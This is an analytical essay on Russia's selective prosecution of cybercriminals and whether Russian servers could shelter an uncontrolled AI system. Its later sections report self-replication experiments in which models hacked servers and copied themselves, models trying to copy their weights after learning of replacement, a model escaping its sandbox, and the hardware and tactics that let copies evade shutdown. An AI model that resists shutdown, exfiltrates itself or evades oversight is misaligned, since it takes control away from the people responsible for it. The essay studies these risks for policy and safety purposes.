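About a week earlier, the United States had sanctioned Cryptex and its alleged operator, Sergei Ivanov, and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. The Record's *Russia arrests nearly 100 with suspected ties to sanctioned crypto exchange* reports that, according to the US Treasury, Cryptex had received more than $51.2 million from ransomware attacks. Recorded Future reports that in December 2024 Ivanov was in pretrial detention and at least two other suspects were under house arrest. No verdict appears to have been reported.

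Investigators named no Russian victims, but the Russian state had its own reason to dislike the business, since an unlicensed payment network lets people move money without the central bank seeing it. Russian courts also punish much smaller networks without any known foreign request. In November 2026 a Moscow court sentenced Artem Tunin to four years for running KiberPay, which cashed out money for illegal online casinos, according to CNews' *Создателя платежной системы посадили на четыре года* (2026). KiberPay handled at most about 8 million roubles a day, while Cryptex and its sister services averaged roughly 300 million a day in 2023, so the Committee hardly needed an American announcement to notice them.

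### Mikhail Matveev and the SugarLocker group

Mikhail Matveev, known as Wazawaka, was an affiliate of several ransomware groups, including LockBit, Conti and Babuk. American prosecutors charged him in May 2023 over attacks including one on the Washington, D.C., police, and the United States offered a reward of up to $10 million for him. He later posted a picture of a T-shirt with his wanted poster on it.

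He had good reason to feel safe. In January 2021 he told a criminal forum that "Mother Russia will help you," provided you loved your country and didn't go abroad, as Krebs on Security (2024) recalls. (The wording is so close to the forum post in Bajak's report that Matveev was probably its author.)

In November 2024, Russian prosecutors charged a 32-year-old hacker with writing malicious software, which carried a sentence of up to four years, according to The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*. A state news agency identified him as Matveev. Prosecutors said he had developed a program that January and meant to use it to encrypt companies' files for ransom. They did not charge him with any of the attacks in the American indictment.

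The next month, a Kaliningrad court sentenced Matveev to 18 months' restriction of freedom (Lypko, 2026, *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors*). This sentence limits where a convict can live and travel but involves no prison time. Matveev reportedly told a researcher that he had also paid two fines and lost a lot of cryptocurrency, but nobody has verified this.

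The published charge mentions no Russian victim. Matveev had claimed to steal from dealers on darknet drug markets, some of them presumably Russian, but they are unlikely to have complained to the police. Intel 471 thought Kaliningrad officials might be extorting Matveev, a local man with tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The light sentence and the reported confiscation fit that theory. Both would also make sense if an honest prosecutor could prove only that Matveev had written a program.

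Earlier in 2024 police had arrested three alleged members of SugarLocker, a short-lived ransomware group. Australia had just sanctioned one of them, Aleksandr Ermakov, for allegedly stealing data on nearly 10 million customers of the health insurer Medibank. Ermakov got two years' probation. A Moscow court declared another, Mikhail Lenin, insane and ordered compulsory treatment. Lenin had admitted to being behind the sale of more than 100 million payment cards stolen from American shops. He said his arrest was revenge because he had reported his former boss's son to the police. Published accounts of the case name no Russian victims.

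### Cases with Russian victims

In October 2025 the Interior Ministry announced the arrest of three young programmers in and around Moscow. It suspected them of creating Meduza, an infostealer that they had sold on criminal forums for about two years. (The program is unrelated to the news site Meduza.) Security researchers had found that the malware shut itself down on computers in Russia and most other former Soviet countries. But the ministry said the group had used it in May 2025 to steal data from an institution in the Astrakhan region, in southern Russia, and investigators charged the three with creating and spreading malware. The arrests came within months of the Astrakhan attack, after two years in which the group had apparently faced no trouble over its foreign victims.

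Hydra, an online drug market that opened in 2015, harmed Russians on a much larger scale. On 17 November 2026 a court in Perm sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Baykov, to ten years for creating a criminal organisation, laundering money and helping with more than 500 drug sales. It also confiscated money and property worth over 1 billion roubles, according to UA.News' *Hydra co-founder Baykov sentenced to 10 years in Russia*. Police brought the case in Perm because many of the hidden drug packages it covered were found there. In December 2024 a court near Moscow had sentenced another organiser, Stanislav Moiseyev, to life in prison.

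German police seized Hydra's servers, which were in Germany, in April 2022, two years before Baykov's arrest. Prosecutors asked for an 18-year sentence for him. Just before the verdict, someone claimed in an anonymous post that he had paid 600 million roubles in bribes for leniency. A former Interior Ministry official confirmed that the case documents published with the post were genuine, but did not confirm the bribery claim.

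Russian courts can impose long sentences even when thefts from Russians are small. Pavel Vrublevsky, the founder of ChronoPay, is serving ten years in a case that involved the theft of 535,000 roubles, a few thousand dollars, from 37 customers of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and about 424 million roubles in forged payments. He denied the charges, but a Moscow appeal court upheld the sentence in October 2026, according to Kommersant's *Павел Врублевский снял железную маску*.

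### An FSB officer jailed for taking hackers' bribes

Grigory Tsaregorodtsev ran a counterintelligence department at the FSB in Perm. In 2016 he discovered a group trading in stolen American payment cards and offered to protect its members for money. They eventually paid him $1.7 million. He bought property and expensive cars and collected 100 gold bars (Sherman, 2024, *Take the bribe but watch your back*).

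In February 2022 the Interior Ministry's computer-crime department arrested six of the hackers. Tsaregorodtsev failed to protect them, and they told investigators about the bribes. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years and fined him 320 million roubles. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had not delivered the protection he had sold.

One fraud expert found the arrests strange because the group's victims were Americans. But many of its customers were reportedly Russians who wanted to hide purchases from financial regulators, and the United States had contacted Russian police about the scheme. Either could have prompted the raid.

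There have been other cases like Tsaregorodtsev's. Marat Tambiev, a senior investigator in Moscow, got 16 years in 2024 for taking bribes from members of the Infraud Organization, an international group of card thieves. One bribe was worth 7.3 billion roubles, or about $77 million, according to Russian Life (2024). Investigators found the keys to his bitcoin wallets in a folder on his laptop, newdosh.media reports. In August 2026 a Moscow court jailed three former police officers for taking a bribe and using forged court orders to steal from Russian customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. Two of them had worked in the Interior Ministry's cybercrime department, according to The Insider's *Троих экс-сотрудников полиции приговорили к 12–14 годам по делу о хищении активов*.

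### Did the arrests answer Operation Endgame?

Operation Endgame is a campaign by Western police forces, announced by the EU police agency Europol in May 2024, against the suppliers of ransomware gangs. Its first targets were loaders, programs that get into a computer and then install other malware. Police seized the servers behind several loaders at once, including IcedID, SmokeLoader and Bumblebee. They also published videos encouraging the criminals to come forward with information, and put suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list. The action against Cryptex in September 2024 was part of the campaign, and a second big round followed in May 2025.

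Recorded Future argues that Russia made the arrests in response to foreign pressure. The best evidence is the timing of the Cryptex case. The case of Fyodor Andreev, an alleged TrickBot member, also fits this explanation. German police named him in May 2024, and Russian media reported his arrest in July.

The other cases fit this explanation less well. Police arrested the SugarLocker suspects before Endgame began, and Tsaregorodtsev was already in prison. The case against Aeza's managers concerned a drug market, and the Meduza case began with a Russian victim. Even the Cryptex raids probably took more than a week to prepare. Recorded Future itself thinks that Russian investigators had been watching the group for some time and used the case when foreign pressure rose. A simpler possibility is that they already had a case and moved quickly because the American announcement had warned the suspects,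 who might otherwise have fled or wiped their computers.

Endgame made criminals nervous enough to discuss safer messaging programs and accuse each other of informing. But Recorded Future counted at least 21 new ransomware programmes openly recruiting affiliates between May 2024 and autumn 2025. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, found that Endgame and similar operations achieved real but temporary gains. According to the study, many groups re-formed because the hosts and exchanges they depended on had largely survived.

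### Five explanations

Russian police seem able to investigate computer crime, so incapacity is a weak explanation for the pattern of arrests. Gostev's defence of the police over RBN, that no victim had complained to them, was a version of this explanation. If the police were incapable, there would be few convictions for computer crime, and large investigations would fail. But Lypko, an analyst at the security company Flare, counted 2,490 convictions in Russia from 2014 to 2025, about 200 a year, without including cases that prosecutors charged as ordinary fraud, and the Cryptex raids covered 14 regions at once. The narrower argument that prosecutors often lack evidence from abroad, and so bring payment-card or malware charges instead, is more convincing. It explains the charges against REvil and perhaps Matveev, but not why nobody has arrested Kovalev, whose address the EU has published.

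Sherman puts more weight on protection that criminals buy from officials. On this view, an officer sells a *krysha*, or roof, for his own profit, and it lasts only as long as he can keep rival agencies away. This predicts an erratic pattern in which rich or well-connected criminals stay free, similar ones go to prison because they paid the wrong man, and officials are occasionally jailed with them. The Tsaregorodtsev and Tambiev cases show that this trade exists. Criminals evidently take it for granted, since a Moscow man allegedly posed as an FSB officer in 2022 to extort money from a member of Conti (Cluley, 2026, *Notorious ransomware gang allegedly blackmailed by fake FSB officer*).

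Sherman also suggests that the FSB chose not to protect Tsaregorodtsev partly to keep its other protection schemes credible, because hackers would stop paying if an officer could take their money and then fail to protect them. There is no direct evidence for this. Tsaregorodtsev was a provincial major, the Interior Ministry had witnesses against him, and his superiors may just have seen no reason to save him.

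The best-known account of the Russian state deliberately managing cybercriminals comes from Recorded Future's three *Dark Covenant* reports. The first, from 2021, introduced a scale of direct, indirect and tacit ties between the state and criminals. The 2023 report said that the war in Ukraine had deepened some of these ties and that well-publicised arrests appeared intended to protect Russia's reputation. The third, from October 2025, described "controlled impunity," under which the authorities protect criminals who supply intelligence and sacrifice those who only handle money. Ruslan Stoyanov, a former Kaspersky manager jailed for treason, had described much the same deal in 2017. According to The Moscow Times, he said that the state let hackers steal abroad with impunity in exchange for their technology and information.

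If the management explanation is right, useful criminals will stay free whatever foreigners say about them, while money launderers and hosts are at risk. Recorded Future explicitly forecast this for the following six to twelve months, and the forecast was fairly accurate. The arrests of the Meduza programmers and the case against Volosovik followed, and Kovalev still appears to be free. According to Lypko, Oleg Nefedov, the alleged founder of the Black Basta ransomware group, also appears to be free.

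Usefulness is hard to observe, and if we infer it from the fact that a man is free, the theory can't be proved wrong. Different agencies also brought the cases. The FSB brought the one against REvil, the Investigative Committee the one against Cryptex, and the Interior Ministry those over Aeza, the Perm cards and Meduza. Some Conti members believed that the agencies wanted different things. If so, the agencies could have produced this pattern without anyone managing it. Hakmeh and colleagues say that Russia's use of criminals and other proxies makes its role easier to deny, but this benefit doesn't prove that the state planned it.

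The report also makes mistakes that favour its thesis. The FSB made the REvil arrests in January 2022 and the eight men spent years in custody, but the report dates the arrests to 2023 and says, as evidence of leniency, that the courts gave suspended sentences. Lypko finds a median sentence of about 6.8 years in the Russian cases he studied, against roughly four in the American ones, although the Russian cases include many with Russian victims.

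A fourth view is that Russia arrests hackers to bargain with foreign governments. Alperovitch said this about REvil, and Lypko agrees, noting that 18 of the 27 cases in which Russia seemed to be cooperating with the West fell in early 2022, on the eve of the invasion of Ukraine. If this view is right, arrests should cluster around negotiations and become rare once there is nothing to negotiate. But the 18 cases may reflect very few separate decisions. The REvil raids took in 14 people and the Perm raid six, so if Lypko counted individuals, these two operations could account for nearly all of the cases. The arrests since 2024 fit this view poorly, because Russia gained no visible concession from any of them.

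Prisoner exchanges show that Russia will trade for some hackers held abroad, but they are not evidence that it arrests hackers at home to trade them.

Russian officials give the fifth explanation, that Russia would cooperate if others did. They say Western governments make accusations in public but send too little evidence through legal channels, and that those governments broke off the 2021 talks. If they are right, Russia should act only when it receives proper evidence. The REvil case partly supports this, since the raids came after formal legal assistance had resumed. But in 2010 the FSB ignored the agreed date for arrests, although the FBI had been sending it material for months. And in 2024 Russian investigators pursued Cryptex and Matveev on domestic charges, apparently without American help, and they could do the same with Bogachev.

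### The cases compared

The table covers the main people and groups Russia could have acted against. It leaves out McColo and Troyak because their companies were apparently outside Russia. "Foreign pressure" includes public charges and sanctions, because governments rarely publish formal requests.

| Case | Harm to Russians | Use to the state | Foreign request or pressure | Diplomatic gain | Outcome in Russia |
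|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website extortion gang, 2006 | None known | None known | British request | None known | Three men got 8 years each |
| Russian Business Network | None known | None known | British | None | No prosecution |
| Roman Seleznev | None known | None known | Americans briefed the FSB in 2009 | None | Free until his arrest abroad |
| Evgeniy Bogachev | None known | Likely | American | None | No arrest reported |
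| Maksim Yakubets | None known | Alleged | American | None | Appears to be free |
| Alexsey Belan | None known | Alleged in a US indictment | American | None | No arrest reported |
| Vitaly Kovalev (Conti) | None known | Possible | American, British, German | None | Appears to be free |
| REvil's eight defendants | None known | None known | American request | Possible | 4½ to 6 years |
| Perm card sellers | None known | None known | American contact | Possible | Six arrested; their FSB protector got 9 years |
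| SugarLocker | None named | None known | Australian sanctions | None known | Probation; compulsory treatment |
| Hydra (Baykov) | Yes, drugs | None known | German seizure of servers | None known | 10 years |
| Cryptex and UAPS | None named | None known | American sanctions and charges | None known | Leader in custody in late 2024 |
| Mikhail Matveev | None named | None known | American charges | None known | 18 months' restriction of freedom |
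| Zservers | None known | None known | Sanctions | None | No arrest reported |
| Aeza | Yes, drugs | Possible | None known before the arrests | None known | Detention; no verdict reported |
| Pavel Vrublevsky | Yes, bank customers | None known | None known | None known | 10 years |
| Meduza malware | Yes, an institution | None known | None known | None known | Three charged |
| KiberPay | Served illegal casinos | None known | None known | None known | 4 years for the organiser |
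| Media Land (Volosovik) | Unclear | Suspected by the US | Sanctions | None known | House arrest |

Harm to Russians is the best predictor of arrest. The authorities made arrests in all four cases where such harm is clear (Hydra, Aeza, Vrublevsky and Meduza), and no foreign government is known to have requested any of them. Lypko's larger collection fits this pattern: about 70 percent of publicised Russian arrests involved domestic victims, though the police may prefer to publicise arrests that please a Russian audience.

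The four men with the strongest alleged ties to the intelligence services, Bogachev, Yakubets, Belan and Kovalev, have all apparently avoided arrest inside Russia. That supports the management theory, but personal protection would explain it equally well, particularly for Yakubets. Usefulness to the state does not reliably prevent arrest, since Aeza's managers were arrested despite the company's links to a pro-Kremlin campaign.

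Nine cases have no known Russian victim and no known use to the state. Foreign governments had shown an interest in all nine, and Russia acted in six: the extortion gang of 2006, REvil, the Perm card sellers, SugarLocker, Cryptex and Matveev. It left RBN, Seleznev and the operators of Zservers alone. Pressure from abroad may therefore help bring about action when a suspect has no protector and no value to an agency. But of the 266 Russians whom Western governments charged or sanctioned between 2000 and 2026, by Lypko's count, only 11 were arrested in Russia, mostly over unrelated domestic matters.

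No single explanation covers every row. The simplest reading is that Russian police pursue people who harm Russians or disrupt the state's control of money, while officials shield some criminals in return for money or intelligence, or because of family ties. Whether anyone else is arrested depends on whether someone in authority has a reason to open a case. In early 2022 that reason was diplomatic. On this reading the Kremlin doesn't need to direct each decision, although it clearly tolerates the result.

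### Gaps in the evidence

The nineteen cases in the table are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. Most are people whom Western police or journalists had already made famous. The table leaves out any hackers who robbed foreigners for years without attracting attention, and including them would make Russia look like a safer haven.

Motives are even harder to establish, because no Russian official has published his reasons for ordering or preventing an arrest. The entries for usefulness and diplomatic gain therefore rest on inference. Much of the evidence comes from Western governments and from companies such as Recorded Future and Flare, which sell information about these criminals. The companies have expertise, but dramatic findings help their business, and outsiders can't check most of their collections of forum posts. Lypko acknowledges that his figures cover only public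 cases on the Western side and lean towards American ones.

Russia also publishes no list of cases that investigators opened and then dropped. In leaked Black Basta chats, a former Conti member said in September 2024 that he had been released from custody, though nobody had announced his arrest. Someone in his position might have bribed an officer, agreed to work for the FSB or convinced the police that they had the wrong person. Each possibility supports a different explanation, but outsiders can't distinguish any of them from a case in which Russia never pursued the criminal.

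## What a dangerous AI system would need from a haven

Much of Volosovik's network was still working two months after he stopped answering his customers. A dangerous AI system might also keep running without the people who started it. How much a haven would protect the system depends on who is running it and whether they know they are.

### Criminals, strangers and officials as operators

Criminals could knowingly run a dangerous model on rented servers, as ransomware gangs rent command servers today. They would need a bulletproof host and police who leave them alone. As long as the model obeyed them, they could switch it off.

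A system could instead copy itself to a server whose owner doesn't know it is there. A small software company in Novosibirsk, for example, might find that its badly maintained server is suddenly very busy. The company would want the system removed, and no official would have an obvious reason to protect the system. The haven would do harm mainly by delaying foreign investigators. An investigator who traced the system to Novosibirsk would have to write to a host that may not answer, or request mutual legal assistance, which is slow.

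The hardest case is probably a state body or favoured company that runs the system, loses control of it and won't admit it. Foreigners would have no separate hosting provider to complain to. The police needed to search the building would answer to the same government, which may treat everything inside as a state secret.

An AI system is uncontrolled if it keeps running and acting when the people responsible for it want to stop it but cannot. A model that follows a gang's instructions is dangerous but not uncontrolled, though the gang could lose control of it later.

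METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, has worked on this problem since 2023. Its first framework asked whether AI agents can "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges," as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts. A system could meet that test without stealing its own files or escaping from its developer. In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown. It used 10,000 H100-class chips as a mark of dangerous scale. (The H100 is a chip for AI work that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.)

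### The hardware for one copy

A model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about one trillion of them. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, they take up:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes

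*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the same size for the top open models, about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard eight-chip server has 640 and two have 1,280. Two servers can hold the model and leave about 280 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Each server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the pair draws up to about 20, or roughly 27 if cooling adds 30 percent.

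Other configurations need less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights fit in one server, usually with some loss of quality. Newer chips have more memory, so one eight-chip server can hold the model even at 8 bits. An operator who accepts slow output may not need AI chips at all. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, so an ordinary server with well over a terabyte of memory could run it at perhaps a few words a second.

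Many criminal uses of AI need far less than this. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing power needed for campaigns of deepfakes, cloned voices and automated social media posts. Ten Nvidia V100s, chips released in 2017, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign in the paper, and a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. But these campaigns are fraud and propaganda, so the estimates are a poor guide to the hardware needed for a system that could resist shutdown.

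### The hardware for 10,000 chips

Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which draw up to 12.75 megawatts, or about 17 with cooling. They could hold 625 copies of the one-trillion-parameter model, and each copy could handle many tasks at once. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so whoever controlled 10,000 might also be able to train a successor.

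The table compares both sizes with two criminal hosts whose machines Dutch police took offline in 2025. Its power figures exclude cooling and are based on an assumed 0.4 kilowatts per ordinary server.

| Installation | Servers | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model at 8 bits | 2 with eight AI chips each | 20 kW |
| Zservers' machines in Amsterdam | 127 ordinary | 50 kW |
| Machines seized in The Hague and Zoetermeer | 250 ordinary | 100 kW |
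| METR's 10,000 chips | 1,250 with eight AI chips each | 12,750 kW |

A criminal host could probably find the electricity for one copy, though two such servers might overload a rack built for ordinary machines. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a common rate in 2025, renting 16 H100s would cost about $23,000 to $35,000 a month, far more than the roughly $600 the Russian Business Network charged for a site. A successful gang could still pay, since the rent would be around 1 percent of Qilin's reported income, which averages nearly $3 million a month.

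No known criminal host has anywhere near 10,000 chips. Some Russian data centres have enough power to run that many. The Kalininsky centre, beside a nuclear power station north-west of Moscow, was designed for about 48 megawatts, nearly three times what the chips would need. The chips are much scarcer than the power. In 2021 the largest supercomputer at Yandex, Russia's main search company, had 1,592 A100s, the generation before the H100, and its three largest together had fewer than 4,000. Russian buyers have presumably acquired more since, but there seems to be no reliable public count.

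A gang could run one copy of a large model, but 10,000 chips at one Russian site would almost certainly belong to the state or to a company the state knows well. A system that copied itself could also reach that total a few chips at a time in dozens of countries, in which case no single haven would matter very much.

### Dependence on smuggled chips

American export controls have barred the sale of such chips to Russia since 2022, but they would do little to stop someone from smuggling in enough to run a single copy of the system. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars at $30,000 each, and the two servers that hold them weigh about 260 kilograms, which one van can carry. Ten thousand chips cost about $300 million, and their servers weigh about 160 tonnes. A smuggler could bring in that many over time, but he would need many suppliers and would risk attracting attention. Chips also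 fail, so a large installation would need a steady supply of replacements.

Export controls also make the chips that do reach Russia harder to locate, because, as Barnett points out, smuggled chips may leave no trace in the sales and financial records that governments would use to find them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the tracking of shipments through manufacturers as technically ready, but gives a low rating to hardware for checking a chip's location remotely. It also rates periodic inspections of data centres as ready, but in Russia those would need the government's consent.

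Criminals can avoid the problem by renting chips abroad through a shell company, though foreign police could then seize the machines.

### What outsiders could detect

Nobody could spot a 20-kilowatt installation from a satellite. Its internet traffic might not stand out either, because a model sending text and commands uses less bandwidth than streaming a film. Copying a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit connection takes about two hours and 13 minutes, but data centres move that much data every day.

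Investigators would most likely find a single copy through its victims, the way they find command servers now. A system that harmed nobody for a while could stay hidden.

A site with 10,000 chips is easier to find. Barnett suggests checking for hidden chips using satellite images, supply-chain records and analysis of power infrastructure. In Russia, analysts would also have to distinguish the site from bitcoin mines, such as one at Bratsk in Siberia built for about 100 megawatts. If a state body had lost control of a system in a well-known data centre, foreign governments would know where it was but would need to learn what was happening inside, probably from an informant or by breaking into its computers.

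### Self-replication in tests

The most relevant experiments come from Palisade Research, an American non-profit. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a prepared server and install a working copy of a model on it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model small enough to run on one AI chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 of 47. These counts exclude refusals, and the larger model refused in 77 of 124 attempts. With so few runs, the smaller model's higher success rate may be due to chance.

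Two American models took the same test but installed the larger Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can now do.

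The researchers also tried a chain of copies on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the small Qwen model on the Canadian machine one instruction. It installed itself on the American machine, and each new copy attacked the next machine until a working copy was running in India. This took two hours and 41 minutes without anyone intervening, which is probably less time than a prosecutor would need to draft a request for legal assistance.

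The test conditions were easy, however. Each server had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the researchers had set up the route to the next target. Every target also had an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most company servers have no comparable chip, so a system looking for unwitting owners in Russia would have to find universities, AI companies or similar organisations, or accept running very slowly.

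The tests measured whether models could copy themselves when instructed to. Air and colleagues cite other work on whether models try to do so without being told. In one experiment, more than half of the models attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. In another, some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. To survive after copying itself, a model would need further skills, such as obtaining money and computers. RepliBench, a separate set of tests, covers some of these skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks in 2025, but RepliBench tested the steps only separately.

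### Events outside the laboratory

AI agents have already attacked real organisations. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a campaign, probably by Chinese state hackers, in which its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. People chose the targets. This resembles the case of criminals who knowingly use a dangerous model, except that these hackers had no copy of the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access to the infrastructure it ran on.

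Air and colleagues also mention that Mythos, a later Anthropic model, found and used real security flaws and got out of its isolated environment, but did not copy its weights.

No publicly reported case appears to involve an AI system that installed itself on a stranger's server and kept running there against its developer's wishes. This is only partly reassuring, because a small installation of this kind would be hard to detect.

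### Why a disconnected system could keep running

Foreign carriers can cut off a Russian network without the Russian government's consent, as they did with the Russian Business Network. If the cutoff is complete, an AI system on that network can no longer reach a hospital in Ohio, rent servers abroad or send instructions to copies in other countries.

But the system itself keeps running, because its weights are on the local machine and the power is still on. Air and colleagues note that their copies had no external dependencies after the transfer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes tests in which a copy survived on a local network with no outside connection.

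The spam botnets stopped when they lost instructions from McColo's servers, but an AI system makes its decisions on the server, so a disconnected copy could continue any work that needed nothing from outside, such as writing attack software. Barnett is most worried about models that can do AI research, since they could make rapid progress just by running. Disconnecting such a model in a state laboratory would stop it from attacking anyone over the internet, but staff could still carry its results out on a disk.

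A brief reconnection might undo the effect of disconnecting a host, as it reportedly did for McColo's customers. A few hours would be enough to send out a terabyte. If the model is already public, only its instructions and notes need to be sent, which could take seconds. Some agents in the Palisade tests downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a large public store of models, though no one had suggested it.

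Foreign carriers also control only the foreign links. A system in Novosibirsk could still connect to other Russian networks and reach the rest of the world through their links abroad. To prevent this, foreign carriers would have to cut off those networks too, along with millions of uninvolved customers. The system could then attack only Russian targets, which might give the Russian authorities a reason to switch it off.

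Disconnection would work best against criminals, who have no use for a model that can't reach victims. It would work less well on a system that had spread to many owners, because its other copies would keep running. A state body may already keep its machines off the public internet, in which case disconnection would have little effect.

### Options for shutting a system down

Shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple, according to Barnett and colleagues, since staff can cut the power. In a haven, the obstacle is finding someone willing to give the order. A Russian host might give it within the hour if its tenant didn't know they were running the system, while a ministry hiding its own failure might refuse for weeks.

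Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers. They suggest research into shutting off parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons that reach many machines. To slow the spread beforehand, they also suggest that cloud companies, banks and freelancing websites check that each new customer is a real person, which would make it harder for a system to rent servers or earn money. Bulletproof hosts already use shell companies to evade such checks, so the checks would probably help more against a system acting alone than against one with criminal helpers.

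According to Barnett, a 2025 paper by Michael Vermeer from the American research institute RAND considers some of the most extreme measures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Barnett thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. A more basic objection to using a pulse against servers in Russia is that a high-altitude pulse strong enough to cover a region comes from a nuclear explosion, so using one over St Petersburg would be a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. Shutting down the internet would hurt every country and still leave the system running on its own machines.

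RAND has also rehearsed the decision in an exercise it ran four times. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The exercise is a better guide to responding to a system that has already spread around the world than to one in a single Russian building, where quiet diplomacy or sabotage might still be enough.

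Even a cooperative haven could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous system. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, because developers make many copies during training and anyone with access can make more. The Amsterdam police could count the 127 machines they took from Zservers, but if Moscow announced that it had unplugged a dangerous system and handed over the disks, another copy could still be on a one-terabyte drive elsewhere.

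## Would Russia protect such servers? The arguments on each side

The Russian authorities have sheltered servers that criminals used against foreigners. This record suggests that they would also shelter Russian servers running a dangerous AI system, if those servers are like the criminal ones in the relevant respects.

It is fair to say that Russia has sheltered criminal hosting and ransomware, if "sheltered" includes simply doing nothing. It is much less certain that servers running a dangerous AI system would be a similar case. Russian police mostly left criminals alone when the victims were foreigners and nobody in authority had a reason to open a case. In some cases, an official who got money or information from the criminals probably also kept the police away. This history is a reason to expect Russia to shelter an AI system only if the same conditions would hold for it.

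The record also mostly covers cases in which foreign governments wanted Russia to arrest somebody or hand over evidence. In an AI emergency, they would mainly want Russia to switch off a machine, which it could do while still refusing to arrest or extradite anyone.

### How far the likeness holds for each kind of operator

Suppose a gang in St Petersburg rents two AI servers and uses an open-weight model to break into American hospitals. The victims are foreign, the gang pays its host, and it may be paying a police officer too. To the Russian police, this gang would differ little from past ransomware gangs except in its software, so they would probably treat it the same way, at least until the model harmed somebody in Russia or the gang lost control of the model.

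The comparison with ransomware mostly fails if a system has copied itself to a server in Novosibirsk without the owner's knowledge. The owner is a Russian victim, since the system is using his chips and electricity, and breaking into his server is a crime under Russian law. He can also unplug the machine without asking anyone. The main danger is that nobody tells him for weeks. But if the system has money and rents its server from a bulletproof host, the host earns from it and no Russian has reason to complain.

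A system that a state body runs but no longer controls is the hardest to compare with the criminal cases. Russia isn't known to have prosecuted any of its officers for hacking foreigners, but it wanted those operations and presumably controlled them. NotPetya, a destructive program from June 2017 that American prosecutors blame on GRU officers, is a closer match. It got into Ukrainian companies through their accounting software, then spread worldwide and hit Russian companies too, including the oil producer Rosneft. Moscow denied responsibility, and no Russian case against the officers is known. So harm to Russians may not lead to prosecution when a state agency causes it. But NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so it doesn't show whether Moscow would have stopped an attack that went on for weeks.

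The Chernobyl accident may be a better guide to the state-run case than any of the hacking cases. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, yet firefighters had reached the reactor within minutes. A government can hide an accident from the world and try hard to end it at the same time. If Moscow did this with an AI system, other countries would lose time to protect their own networks, but the system might not run for long. The comparison is imperfect, because the reactor was killing people at the site, while a misbehaving AI system might look harmless to the staff running it and still be doing useful work.

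### Why Russia might leave the system running

Russian officials might not believe the warning. They complained of thin evidence in the REvil case, even though the harm there was obvious. A server running a dangerous model looks much like one running a harmless model, so an inspection could confirm that the model is there without showing why it is dangerous. Experts might also disagree. Barnett expects disputes over how risky using a very capable model would be, and strong incentives to build one anyway. Distrust would matter less if the system had already attacked somebody, since Russian officials could match the victims' records with the server's traffic.

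Russian officials might also suspect that the request was a trick. A rival who wanted to cripple Russia's best AI project could claim that it was out of control. Well-known Americans, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, have argued for sabotage in print. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten rivals' AI projects with anything from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. They think such threats would deter any state from seeking AI dominance, and they count a state's accidental loss of control among the dangers that justify sabotage. A Russian general who reads this could reasonably wonder whether an American warning was an attempt to stop a Russian project without attacking it.

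Putin expressed a similar fear in November 2026. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he told AI Journey, a conference held by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, that Russia must not again be in a position where someone abroad presses a "button" and everything stops working. He was talking about dependence on foreign technology, but an official who shares this view would be reluctant to stop a Russian system on Washington's word.

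The fear of a trick is a good reason to keep foreigners out of the building but a weaker reason to leave the machines on, because Russian engineers could cut the power and examine the system themselves without telling the Americans anything. The suspicion also applies mainly to large state projects, and would be hard to justify if the request were to check two servers at a software company.

The system could be valuable to the state. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* reports that the orders and proposals in Putin's speech included nuclear power stations to supply AI with energy and public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly. He said Russia was betting on its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. Advanced chips are hard to get in Russia, so stopping the country's most capable system would be a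 significant loss to the state.

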